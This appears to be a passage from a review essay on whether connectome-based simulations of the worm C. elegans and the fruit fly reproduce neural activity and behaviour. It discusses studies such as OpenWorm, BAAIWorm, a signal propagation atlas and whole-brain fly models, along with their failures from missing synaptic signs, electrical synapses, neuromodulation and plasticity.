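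In the 2018 version, the project's members set the dynamics of the neurons by hand because experimenters had made electrode recordings of only a small minority of the worm's ion channels. The project was filling the gaps with data from similar channels in other species. Signals also ran only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated neurons received no information about the worm's posture or what it touched.

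Both limits remain in the simulation that OpenWorm (2026) described in its February roadmap. All 302 simulated neurons are identical, with four types of ion channel based on recordings from muscle, and the body still sends no signals back to them. OpenWorm reports that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of those of real worms. This is hard to assess because the roadmap describes runs of 15 milliseconds and lists the software for checking movement as broken. A crawling worm takes a second or more to complete one wave, so the frequency must come from longer runs. OpenWorm planned to give the simulation 128 distinct classes of neuron by September 2026 and a sense of touch by December.

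*How We Know It's Working*, part of the OpenWorm project's documentation, warns against judging a simulation only by how the worm crawls, because a simulated worm might look right while its neurons fire for the wrong reasons. The first change anyone made would then break it. The developers now want every change to the software to pass tests of single cells, network activity and responses to interference, as well as movement.

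In 2014 Timothy Busbice gave a much simpler demonstration by connecting a simulation of the worm's wiring to a small wheeled robot in place of the worm's body. The robot moved around a room and backed away from obstacles. Valencia Urbina, Cannas and Gleiser (2023), in *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, rebuilt the robot and recorded all of its simulated neurons.

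The robot's programmers copied the connections and their weights from the worm's connectome and chose everything else. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, passes on a signal when the total exceeds 30, and resets to zero. A distance sensor activates neurons associated with avoidance when an obstacle comes within 30 centimetres. The program adds up the signals that would have gone to the worm's left and right muscles and uses the two totals to drive the robot's two wheels.

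The robot needed very little careful tuning, since any threshold between 10 and 100 gave similar results. When Valencia Urbina and colleagues randomised the wiring but kept the number and weights of the connections the same, the robot lost its behaviour, so the real wiring mattered. But the task was easy, because biologists already knew that the chosen sensory neurons make a worm back up, and the robot only had to use their signal to reverse its wheels. We learn nothing from this experiment about how the worm makes the waves it crawls with.

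The robot's neurons also formed three synchronised groups, which Valencia Urbina and colleagues compare with groups seen in living worms. The groups oscillated at about 0.165, 0.332 and 0.496 times a second. The simulation updates once a second, so these rates are close to once every six, three and two steps. The rhythms may therefore depend a good deal on the length of the step, although they too disappeared when the wiring was random.

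### A worm in a virtual world

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024, is much more ambitious. It connects a detailed simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and environment, with signals travelling both ways. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from their institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, explains how it works.

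Unlike Shiu's fly model, BAAIWorm divides each neuron into compartments for the cell body and its branches, and places the synapses and gap junctions along the branches. This matters because signals can weaken as they travel along a branch. The connectome determined which neurons connect, but the researchers set the strengths of those connections, along with synaptic delays and other parameters, by adjusting them repeatedly until the simulated neurons' electrical behaviour matched measurements from real worms.

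The simulated worm has 96 muscles, arranged for convenience in four rows of 24, while a real worm has 95. It moves through a simulated fluid that produces thrust and drag, and the concentration of food varies from place to place. The worm senses this concentration, its neurons respond, and its muscles contract, which moves the worm and changes what it senses next.

BAAIWorm, a simulation of the worm's nervous system and body, reproduced the way the worm moves. Altering the simulated synaptic connections changed the movement, which showed that the simulated nervous system was controlling the body. Researchers would need to make the same alterations in living worms to show that it controls the body as a real worm's nervous system does. The simulation's senses are simplified, and the team leaves more complex sensory responses and behaviours to future versions.

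*Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, describes modWorm, a similar model that combines the complete connectome with seven modules for processes such as muscle contraction and the sense of posture. Stimulating the appropriate neurons or pushing on the body makes the simulated worm move forwards or backwards. After OpenWorm, BAAIWorm and modWorm, locomotion is still the behaviour that modellers can best reproduce, partly because it is the easiest to measure and partly because many different networks can produce a rhythmic wave. A team at the University of Washington trained a system containing the worm's connectome to walk in a simulated fly's body.

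### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A better test of the wiring is whether it predicts the neurons' activity. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, biologists could first make this comparison across the whole brain in 2021, when coloured markers let them identify individual neurons in recordings. They found no correlation between the wiring and the activity, and an independent team got the same result a year later. But both teams recorded spontaneous activity, which can't show the effect of a connection from a neuron that stays silent.

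In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by activating neurons directly. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and contain a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, a sign of activity. They held each worm still but awake under a microscope, aimed a laser at one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and watched the others. They moved to another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes.

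Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, about two-thirds of all the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron changed the activity of the other consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test, and they call these pairs functionally connected. A second test identified pairs that reliably did not respond. Many pairs passed neither test because their responses varied too much between trials and between worms. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, but the true share is probably higher, since inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

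A signal may reach a neuron by several routes, some crossing many synapses, so the researchers couldn't compare these responses directly with synapse counts. Instead, they simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from the genes each neuron expresses, and made standard assumptions about everything else. Then they activated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with those of the living worms.

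The wiring did partly predict how neurons affect one another. Neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons further apart in the network, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. For example, the neuron AVE activated AVA, with which it makes many synapses and gap junctions. Both neurons help the worm move backwards.

However, the simulation failed to predict how strongly each neuron would respond. Its $R^2$ was below zero, meaning its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse were reliably unresponsive, and some with almost no predicted response reacted strongly.

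One possible reason is that the assumed strengths and signs were wrong. The neuron AFD, for instance, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY by releasing a peptide. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strength and sign of every connection in the wiring diagram to the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.

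### Signals that bypass the synapses

They then looked for signals that travel outside the wiring. Neurons store peptides and some other neuromodulators in packets called dense-core vesicles, and worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* have trouble releasing these chemicals. A response that depends on such a signal should weaken or disappear in the mutants, while one carried by ordinary synapses should survive.

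The 18 mutant worms had a smaller proportion of functional connections than normal worms, and their activity agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. The clearest example was the neuron RID, which has only a few, weak outgoing synapses. Three types of neuron responded strongly to RID in normal worms, although the simulation predicted that they would not respond. In the mutants, these responses were reduced or absent. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

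The team also searched the whole atlas for pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but reliably unresponsive in the mutants, and found 53. These pairs may communicate without using synapses at all. They are only 4% of the functional connections in normal worms, but the search would miss any pair that uses both synapses and peptides. Some of the signals took less than a second, about as long as those of other functional connections, although neuromodulators are usually thought of as slow background influences.

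The worms in these experiments weren't entirely normal. The added genes slowed them to an average of 0.02 or 0.03 millimetres a second instead of 0.15, and the experimenters held them still. Some of the disagreement could also come from the simulation's assumptions about timing and other unmeasured properties. Those assumptions wouldn't explain the RID result or the unresponsive pairs with direct synapses, because both are visible without simulation.

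Randi and colleagues also recorded spontaneous activity in other worms and tried to predict which neurons would be active together. Synapse counts alone predicted this badly, the simulation did somewhat better, and the atlas of measured responses did best. This is a practical reason to measure how neurons affect each other instead of inferring it from the wiring diagram.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped which of the worm's neurons could signal to each other through peptides. They started from an earlier laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor. They kept only the peptides that activated a receptor at low concentrations, which left 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. They used gene expression data to find which neurons make each peptide and which have its receptor. They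 counted two neurons as connected if the first makes a peptide that the second can detect and both have branches in the same nerve bundle.

The resulting peptide network includes 34% of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5% for chemical synapses. If peptides can also travel between nerve bundles in the same part of the body, as several cases suggest, the figure rises to 44%. Only about 5% of the peptide connections join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. The neuron types AVD and PQR could communicate through 18 combinations of peptide and receptor. The CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but the peptide network connects them strongly to the rest of the nervous system.

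This map shows only possible signals. A neuron that makes a peptide may rarely release enough of it to affect a particular neighbour, so the 34% can't be read as the share of neurons that influence each other. The map probably also misses some signals, because Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues had peptide partners for only 51 of the worm's roughly 150 known or suspected peptide receptors. The experiments still give the map some support, because AVD, one of the best-connected neurons in the peptide network, appeared often among the 53 pairs that seem to communicate without synapses.

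### Keeping the wiring and fitting the strengths

These results made the connectome look like a poor basis for a simulation, but later work from the same laboratory was much more favourable to it. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, used the recordings from the atlas to train a model that kept the worm's wiring. In its simplest form, such a model is

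$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the activity of all the neurons at time $t$, $u_t$ is the stimulation from the laser and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. $A$ is a table of connection strengths. Training can change an entry in $A$ only where the connectome has a synapse, and the other entries stay at zero. A signal can still reach a neuron that has no synapse with the stimulated one, because it crosses one connection per step. After two steps its effect depends on $A^2$, which includes every route through one intermediate neuron.

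Creamer and colleagues tested the model on worms they hadn't used to train it. Its accuracy in predicting neurons' responses to stimulation was 92% of the maximum possible, given how much the worms' own responses vary. Models with equally sparse but shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that aren't in the connectome didn't help. The model could also predict the activity of some neurons from that of others.

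The 92% is relative to how well activity matches from one worm to another, so it isn't the share of activity that the model explained. Because the worms vary a great deal, a model could come close to that limit and still predict any single response badly. The figure is also on a different scale from the $R^2$ that Randi and colleagues reported. But the shuffled control shows that the wiring carries a lot of information about how signals spread, which the atlas alone had left in doubt.

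It is less clear what happened to the peptides. Creamer told The Transmitter that signalling outside synapses might not account for most communication in the worm but could be very important for particular connections, and that variation between animals may hide some of it. Training might also have attributed a peptide's effect to a chain of synapses joining the same two neurons, so that the model predicts the correct response through the wrong pathway. Comparing the model with the mutant worms could test this. If the fitted model still predicts a response between two neurons when real worms without peptide release show none, its synapses are reproducing the peptide's effect. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine suggested a similar check, testing the model on a part of the nervous system whose pathways biologists already understand.

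Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, fitted a simulation of the worm's neurons to calcium recordings, then used it to predict the activity of neurons they had withheld. Its predictions were significantly better with the connectome than without it.

*A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of the neurons that switch the worm between crawling forwards and backwards. Its developers took the locations of the synapses and gap junctions from the connectome and fitted the signs and strengths of these connections to recordings. The model switched between the two states at irregular intervals, as the worm does, but it relied heavily on input signals taken from recordings of living worms. The published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model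 reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, reports that without any input the network settles into a steady state in which the forward neurons are more active than the reversal neurons. This would fit the worm's usual behaviour of crawling forwards.

These fitted models all reproduce neural activity, but not the behaviour of a whole worm. BAAIWorm and modWorm include simulated bodies, but neither has been shown to reproduce the responses in the atlas when each neuron is stimulated in turn. OpenWorm plans to require a correlation of at least 0.5 between its simulated network's responses and the measured ones.

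### Missing data or the wrong level

The Asterisk essay argues that the worm's wiring diagram has not led to a working copy because data are missing on synaptic strengths, the neurons' electrical properties and learning. This is one of the two main explanations. The essay proposes recording the whole brains of thousands of worms during many kinds of behaviour, then using software to search for equations that fit the recordings. If missing data is the obstacle, a model that adds one set of measured values to the wiring should eventually predict what worms do in situations not used for the fitting, and its errors should keep shrinking as the data improve.

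The other explanation is that wiring is the wrong level to copy. When recordings from the 2021 study led by Eviatar Yemini failed to match the connectome, some of his colleagues refused to believe the result. Others, he told The Transmitter, saw "a natural distinction between hardware and software", much as Movshon had. On this view, behaviour comes from the pattern of activity across the whole nervous system, which changes with the animal's chemical state. Connection strengths fitted in one state should then fail in another, however many recordings were used to fit them. A model of the overall pattern that ignored the wiring might predict behaviour just as well.

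Some of the evidence does favour this second view. In another study, Leifer's group compared how neurons cluster in the wiring diagram with how they cluster in the atlas. Outside the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, the clusters didn't match, and the neurons with the most synaptic connections were mostly not the ones with the most functional connections. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded from worms as they behaved and found that the activity of some neurons reflects different aspects of behaviour depending on the animal's state. An atlas averaged over many trials would blur such changes. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* makes this criticism, noting that a worm can learn within a one-minute trial and that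 each worm's neural activity is unique.

But shuffling the wiring made a large difference to the fitted models, so the stronger version of the second view, that the wiring is simply irrelevant, looks wrong, at least for how signals spread over a few seconds in a worm that is being held still. It is still unclear whether the effects of hunger, arousal and learning can be added to the wiring as further measurements. If biologists could measure the relevant peptides and work out how each one changes the connections, the animal's state would be one more kind of missing data. But if the model had to be refitted for every state, with no rule for getting from one to the next, the wiring would be of little use for predicting anything new.

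Researchers could help to decide this by fitting a model to well-fed worms, then using it to predict how signals would spread in hungry ones, given only the change in their chemistry. Creamer and colleagues' test doesn't settle the matter, because the worms they held back for testing came from the same kind of experiment as the worms they trained their model on. Leifer has said he would like to put worms into a particular state, such as hunger or arousal, and see how their signalling changes.

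Supporters of the missing-data view have also made optimistic forecasts. In 2011 David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned to use light to disturb the neurons of living worms many thousands of times and record the effects. He wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012, so the forecast failed partly because nobody had collected the data. Randi and colleagues have since done an experiment much like the one he planned. It didn't produce a simulated worm, but it made the fitted models possible, roughly as one would expect if missing data were a large part of the problem.

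Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose a version of this strategy for the fly. They would stimulate neurons with light and estimate how strongly each one affects the others, using the connectome as an initial guess to be corrected by the data. In tests on a simulated fly brain, starting from the connectome made errors at least ten times smaller for the same length of experiment. They caution that the real effects may be only weakly related to the connectome and will probably depend on the state of the nervous system, so the fly may pose the same problem as the worm.

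According to Asterisk, current microscopes can follow neurons through only about three-quarters of a millimetre of living tissue, which is enough for a worm, a fly or a larval zebrafish but not for a mouse. To simulate a bigger brain, researchers would have to infer the activity of most of its neurons from structure and other indirect evidence. They would first need to learn to do this reliably in an animal small enough that they can check their inferences.

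## Which unrecorded properties change behaviour

In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) recorded how neurons in the fly's visual system respond to light and examined which responses could be predicted from the connectome. Such comparisons can show where predictions from wiring fail, but usually not which property missing from the connectome is responsible. Other researchers have since varied these missing properties in simulations of the fly's brain and measured the effect.

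### Recordings from the fly's visual system

Currier and Clandinin recorded from about 500 neurons in the medulla, a part of the optic lobe that visual signals must pass through. They used flies in which a sparse, random set of neurons glowed when active, so they could identify each neuron's type by its shape. They showed the flies flickering patterns of blue and ultraviolet light, then worked out which parts of the visual field affected each neuron, and how quickly. Their March 2025 preprint reports on 91 cell types, and the abstract of the published version reports on 43.

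Currier (2025) reports in *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* that the connectome accurately predicted some kinds of response: which cells prefer edges at a certain angle, which prefer motion in a certain direction, and which colours they prefer. Li (2025), summarising the published study, lists Dm3 and TmY9 among the cells that behaved as predicted. This bears out Seung's prediction that both respond to oriented edges.

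The connectome poorly predicted the size of the area each neuron responds to. Li reports a correlation of 0.19 between that area and the size of the neuron's branches, which was not statistically significant.

Currier and Clandinin also tested how neurons combine their inputs. Currier reports that the usual method, a sum of all inputs weighted by synapse count, described the real responses poorly. The strongest inputs had more influence than their synapse counts suggested, and they tended to respond similarly to one another. Li's summary defines a strong connection as one that supplies at least 5% of a neuron's input, and only about a tenth of all connections are that strong. A model based on strong inputs did better than the full weighted sum for 28 of 43 cell types.

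Cell types with similar responses tended to have similar connections, but types with similar connections did not generally have similar responses. Currier attributes this asymmetry to differences between cell types being distributed differently in wiring than in responses. It could arise if two types shared dozens of weak input partners but differed in one strong one. They would look alike in a comparison of all their connections but respond differently. Two types with the same inputs could also respond differently because their thresholds differ, which is the problem Seung met with LC10e.

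Some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers summarised the wiring. They compared tables of how many synapses each cell type receives from each other type, which don't show where in the visual field the inputs come from. The motion-detecting T4 cells prefer different directions largely because their inhibition comes from different sides. A full connectome contains that information, so a better summary might predict responses better.

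Clandinin told The Transmitter that simulations based on connectomes might give a "sketch" of what a brain area does. He compared them to a pointillist painting and said some of the papers "have tried to stare at every dot," though the picture makes sense only from a distance.

The modellers mostly accept that their models are incomplete. Lappalainen and colleagues call their model reductionist and say that it can't account for electrical synapses, neuromodulation or synapses that respond nonlinearly, but that richer models could follow. *Linking structure and function* (2025), published in *Nature Methods*, offers a firmer defence, arguing that the fly maps already show that function can be predicted from structure. Macke told The Transmitter that he wants models accurate enough to use for planning experiments instead of explaining them afterwards. According to World Wide (2025), a listing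 of neuroscience talks, Seung has pointed out that about half of the cell types in the optic lobe were unknown before the connectome. The wiring is the only basis for guessing what those cells do.

That is a good defence of connectomes as a research tool, because an experimenter can check each prediction before relying on it. It is less useful for building a copy, because the copy depends on all of the guesses at once.

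### Excitation and inhibition

Shiu's feeding model and the visual models got worse when modellers reversed or withheld the signs of whole groups of neurons. Actual maps contain far fewer sign errors.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated the 2026 female map with Shiu's model parameters unchanged. The map's annotations list a single verified transmitter for 60,448 neurons. The sign predicted from the images is wrong for 2,732 of these (4.5%), which make only 1.5% of the map's synapses.

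One of these errors has a large effect. The software classified the two APL neurons, one on each side of the brain, as excitatory. In fact they inhibit the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. In a living fly, only 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond to a smell, partly because of this inhibition. In the simulation, 68% responded. When Minnick and colleagues corrected the two APL neurons, the figure fell to 42%. Correcting every verified sign in the map also gave 42%, so these two cells account for nearly all of the improvement.

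The average accuracy of the predictions is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the errors do. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) simulated both the female and the male maps and also corrected APL by hand in the female. For escape and flight, it also corrected the two PSI neurons, which the software had classified as inhibitory although they excite the motor neurons of the flight muscles. Modellers can find such errors only where physiologists have already studied the cell. In a less familiar circuit, they would probably accept the model's wrong output as a prediction of behaviour.

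### Synapse count and strength

The strength of a connection depends on how much transmitter the sending neuron releases, how many receptors the target has, and where on the target the synapses lie. The synapse count measures none of these directly. In the medulla, according to Li, the strength of a neuron's response had a significant correlation of 0.55 with the density of the synapses it receives, but no significant correlation with their number.

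Modellers also disagree about how to use the synapse count. Waitzmann, Fritz and colleagues (2025) describe two options: the absolute number of synapses and their share of the target neuron's total input. Ten synapses are 10% of the input to a neuron that receives 100, but 0.2% for one that receives 5,000. Absolute numbers are hard to compare between maps. The male map has 124 million usable synapses and the female map about 42 million, so Muñoz Arias had to lower the effect of each synapse from 0.275 to 0.18 mV to keep the male's simulated brain from responding too widely. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) uses a much larger value, 1.5 mV, chosen so that enough of the medulla would fire.

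Minnick and colleagues found that the share of a target's input that a pathway supplies was a good guide to whether the pathway works. They stimulated neurons with known roles in behaviour and checked whether the signal reached its known target. Of the pathways they tested onto a specific neuron, all those that supplied at least 2% of the target's input worked at some level of stimulation, and all seven that supplied 0.03% or less failed. The exact boundary depends on the model's settings.

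One failure involves an ordinary reflex, in which a fly extends its proboscis when its feet touch sugar. Sugar-sensing neurons in the legs never activated the motor neuron MN9 in Minnick's simulation or in either of Muñoz Arias's. The route to MN9 is three or four synapses long from the legs, but two from the mouthparts, and Muñoz Arias calculated that each leg neuron excites MN9 20 to 500 times more weakly than a mouthpart neuron does. The map includes all the leg neurons' outputs, so missing wiring probably isn't the reason. Something that the synapse counts don't show must strengthen this signal in a living fly.

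Moderate errors in connection strength did little harm in Shiu's model. But when Muñoz Arias kept every connection and shuffled the synapse counts among each neuron's outputs, MN9 almost stopped responding to sugar and the rhythm in the legs disappeared. When Muñoz Arias instead exchanged partners within the same cell type, MN9 responded about as strongly as before, or more so. A feeding model therefore needs roughly the right strength between each pair of cell types, but not the right partners for every individual neuron.

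Even the preparation of the data can change the results. Minnick's group and Muñoz Arias used the same female fly, the same neuron model and the same 0.275 mV. But MN9's response to sugar reached 1.9 spikes a second in Minnick's simulation and about 20 in Muñoz Arias's. Minnick's version of the map contained 35.7 million synapses and Muñoz Arias's contained 41.8 million, which may explain part of the gap.

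Pospisil and colleagues propose measuring neurons' true effects on each other by stimulating them with a laser at random times. If two neurons are active together, a third may be driving both. Random stimulation avoids this problem because brain activity doesn't affect when the laser fires, so any consistent response in a second neuron must come from the neuron under the laser. Measuring every pair this way would take an impractical amount of data, but experimenters could start with the strongest patterns of activity in the team's analysis of the fly's wiring, since each involves relatively few neurons.

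### Electrical synapses

A simulation that lacked electrical synapses failed to reproduce the whole pathway for the fly's escape jump. In a living fly, neurons that detect an approaching object excite the giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers take-off. Minnick and colleagues reproduced this step from the wiring. When they stimulated the visual neurons called LPLC2 at 40 spikes a second, the giant fibre fired at about 45. The signal went no further, because the two giant fibres make only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neurons for the jump, and the simulation lacked the electrical synapses that also link them in flies.

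The researchers then strengthened the link by hand. With the equivalent of 104 extra chemical synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired at 19 spikes a second, and with 208 it fired once for every giant fibre spike. Muñoz Arias instead added a fast one-way link, and the motor neuron responded within 0.2 milliseconds, close to the 0.3 measured in flies. Repairing this electrical synapse, the best known, restored the jump signal, but the motor neurons of the flight muscles, which should fire during the same escape, responded to at most half of the spikes in the male and none in the female.

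Leaving out electrical synapses makes the simulated smell system far too active. The antennal lobe, the brain's first relay for smell, contains local neurons that excite their neighbours largely through electrical synapses. These neurons also have many chemical synapses, which the simulation treats as full-strength excitation. In Minnick's simulation, weak input started a loop of activity that continued after the input stopped. About two-thirds of the Kenyon cells fired whether or not there was a smell, and different smells produced nearly the same response.

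Researchers have controlled this runaway activity in three ways. Minnick and colleagues reduced the local neurons' output to 15% of its original strength, after which about 6% of the Kenyon cells responded to a smell. Muñoz Arias deleted 36,261 of these neurons' connections from the female map. Working with the 2024 brain map, Asis (*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, 2026) made 44 of the local neurons inhibitory. That left too few Kenyon cells active, so Asis also made the Kenyon cells' inputs eight times stronger. The three resulting models of the antennal lobe differ, and Asis's has inhibitory neurons where the fly has excitatory ones. We can't tell from the number of active Kenyon cells which model is closest to the fly.

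Modellers cannot yet add all the electrical synapses from data, so they can add only the ones that physiologists have already found. The Transmitter reports that scientists at Janelia are creating markers that could be used to identify these synapses in a connectome.

### Excitability

The three classes of Kenyon cell differ in excitability. Imaging studies cited by Liu found that a smell activates about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells.

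In one version of the mushroom-body model, Liu made all the cell classes equally excitable. Only 2 to 8% of the active cells were then α′β′ cells, far below the share that imaging implies, and the model learned better with the real wiring than with shuffled wiring. This result came from the common assumption that neurons differ only in their connections, not from tuning the model to produce it. The assumption hid the main model's failure to learn when the α′β′ share was realistic.

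Liu's model of the fly's compass was less fragile. Liu compared the real connections of the PEN cells, which help to move the compass bump, with shuffled ones. Each network was scored on how well it remembered a heading, with 1 being perfect memory. As Liu varied the unmeasured strength of one type of inhibition across its plausible range, the real wiring's advantage fell from 0.72 to 0.22, but the shuffled wiring never did better.

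Excitability and synaptic strength are hard to tell apart in a fitted model. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* repaired the T4d cells that preferred dark to light by replacing their resting voltage and time constant along with the strengths of all ten types of input. The repair worked, but it doesn't show which of those values had been wrong.

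How a neuron turns input into output also matters for walking. Muñoz Arias simulated the leg circuits with spiking neurons and found a rhythm in at most 5% of 4,320 runs. With the smoothly varying neurons that Pugliese and colleagues used, and a smooth command from the brain, an average of about five of the six legs produced a rhythm in the male and three in the female. Pugliese's three-neuron circuit did oscillate with spiking neurons, but the full network produced a rhythm much less reliably with them than with smoothly varying ones.

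### Resting activity

Shiu's model got the Phantom neuron wrong because its simulated neurons don't fire at rest. Minnick and colleagues tested this problem more widely by giving every neuron weak random input.

The largest change was in steering. Activating the descending neuron DNa01 on one side makes a living fly turn towards that side. The researchers connected the simulated leg motor neurons to a simulated body, in which legs with more active motor neurons take longer strides. Driving the left DNa01 for two seconds turned the simulated fly 219 degrees to the right when the smell neurons were silent, and 86 degrees to the left, the correct direction, when they were active at 40 spikes a second. Recordings from the simulated nerve cord suggest that the turn reversed because the smell neurons gave DNa01 background activity to reduce. DNa01 then reduced activity on its own side, which would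 shorten the strides there, whereas in a silent nerve cord it could only add activity.

The added input made some other results worse. The response to looming fell from about 45 spikes a second to 24.5 when each neuron received 2 random background inputs a second, and to 5.2 when each received 10. MN9's response to sugar, already weak in this simulation, no longer counted as a response at the lowest background level. Real resting activity differs between neurons, and the animal's circuits presumably work well with it. Because giving every neuron the same amount of noise fixed steering but disrupted feeding, researchers would need to measure how resting activity varies from neuron to neuron.

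Pospisil and colleagues note that microscopes can image activity across the fly's whole brain, but that neurons' branches are packed so densely that it is hard to separate one neuron's activity from another's.

### Neuromodulators and internal state

Neuromodulators probably affect behaviour more than the fly simulations can show, because the models by Liu, Asis, Muñoz Arias and Minnick's group all leave out most of what neuromodulators do. We therefore have no estimate from a whole-brain fly model of how much adding neuromodulation properly would change behaviour.

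The evidence comes from living animals, including the peptide signals in the worm, the rhythms of the crustacean stomach and the Usnea neuron in the fly's feeding circuit. The simulations also fail in ways that point to internal state. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water, but in Minnick's simulation water alone produced no response. Activating the descending neuron DNp09 can make a fly run or freeze, depending on its state. In the simulation, activating it had almost no effect on a silent nerve cord. When the cord had background activity, activating DNp09 made the leg motor neurons less active, which would fit freezing but not running.

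A modeller can imitate a fly's hunger by making the sugar neurons respond more strongly, but only after someone has discovered which neurons hunger affects and by how much. Hunger also changes behaviours other than feeding, so adjusting one pathway won't reproduce all its effects.

The wiring shows some of the ways behaviour depends on context. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a companion study that used Shiu's model to identify separate circuits for stopping in different situations. If each situation activates different neurons, a connectome can contain the pathway for each. A connectome is less useful when a hormone or peptide changes how the same neurons respond to the same input.

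### Plasticity

A connectome may contain traces of what the fly had learned, but it doesn't show how synapses change, so a simulation that copies the map exactly can't learn anything new. Adriane Otopalik of Janelia told The Transmitter that such change "is what makes a brain a brain", and that it seemed odd to design a model that ignores it.

Asis added learning to the 2024 brain map by allowing changes only in the 18,674 connections from Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons. In living flies, dopamine weakens these connections when it arrives together with a smell. The simulated fly has no sense of pain, so Asis delivered punishment by directly activating 12 dopamine neurons. After 30 pairings of a smell with punishment, the response to that smell in the output neurons that promote approach had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second. A combined measure of avoidance changed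 about an eighth as much for another smell presented without punishment.

The trained brain could also learn a second smell, 85.5% as strongly as an untrained brain did, while keeping most of the first memory. It needed another rule to unlearn and relearn repeatedly, under which dopamine that arrives before the smell strengthens the synapse. A simulated fly completed all four cycles of learning and unlearning with this rule, but only one with the original rule.

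These results depend heavily on choices that the map doesn't determine. When Asis reduced the strengthening of the Kenyon cells' inputs from eightfold to sixfold, the first memory was about half as strong and the second about a quarter as strong. Asis had also discarded every connection with fewer than five synapses. Keeping them made the effects of training two to three times larger. It also meant that learning the second smell weakened the first memory less than an equal period of rest did, whereas without them it had weakened the memory more. Weak connections evidently matter in this model when there are enough of them, even though Currier and Clandinin found that a few strong inputs dominate the responses of visual neurons.

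Minnick and colleagues found a more basic failure when they added learning to their own model. Learning an association requires a synapse to weaken more when the smell and the punishment occur together. In the unrepaired network, punishment alone weakened the synapses from 0.513 mV to 0.183, almost as much as punishment with a smell, which weakened them to 0.138. This happened because the Kenyon cells fired all the time, so punishment always coincided with activity. After the repair to the antennal lobe, punishment alone left the synapses at 0.508 mV, while punishment with a smell weakened them to 0.195. The learning rule was the same in both cases, so the error in the antennal lobe had prevented learning elsewhere in the brain.

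Both models cover learning from punishment only. Asis couldn't test reward, because sugar didn't activate the simulated reward neurons at the settings used.

### Differences between flies

Muñoz Arias used the female and male maps to test whether a result holds in more than one animal. Both simulated flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar, resisted a push on a leg joint and turned when the same descending neuron was active. Only the male produced a take-off signal in response to a looming object, and only the male backed away when something touched an antenna.

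Some of the differences arise because the data on the female's left visual system are incomplete. Others come from specific connections in the maps, such as those from the halteres, small organs behind the wings that sense rotation. In the male, haltere signals alone made motor neurons of the flight muscles fire at around 30 spikes a second, while in the female one group of these neurons barely fired and the other was silent. The shortest excitatory routes from the halteres to these neurons are 4 to 20 times stronger in the male. This could be a difference between the sexes, two individuals, or two reconstructions, and one animal of each sex isn't enough to tell which.

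Differences between maps could well come from reconstruction rather than from the flies themselves. Minnick and colleagues note that the female map shows an average of 37 outgoing links per Kenyon cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier whole-brain map. Real flies are unlikely to differ that much. Yad and Nabila had the same difficulty with their four compass circuits, which came from three groups. They treat their estimates of the differences between flies as upper limits, because matching neurons from one fly to another also introduces errors.

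A behaviour that appears in several maps is a reasonable target for a copy of a typical fly. A copy of one particular fly must also reproduce how that fly differs from others, and researchers can't yet reliably separate those differences from mistakes in the maps.

### Reflexes, learned behaviour and mammals

Short reflexes tolerate more error than behaviour that depends on learning or internal state, at least when the error is in the strength of connections. Shiu's model lost only a little accuracy when every synapse was 30% weaker, whereas weakening one set of connections by a quarter halved the first memory in Asis's model. The two measures aren't strictly comparable. But the difference makes sense, because a memory depends on which neurons were active during training and can change how the fly responds for a long time.

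A missing link disrupts a reflex much more. The escape jump is one of the fly's fastest and simplest actions, but the simulation couldn't produce it without an electrical synapse. The simulation also fails to reproduce the response to sugar on the feet, and nobody has identified why. We can't assume that a simulation will reproduce a behaviour correctly just because the behaviour is simple.

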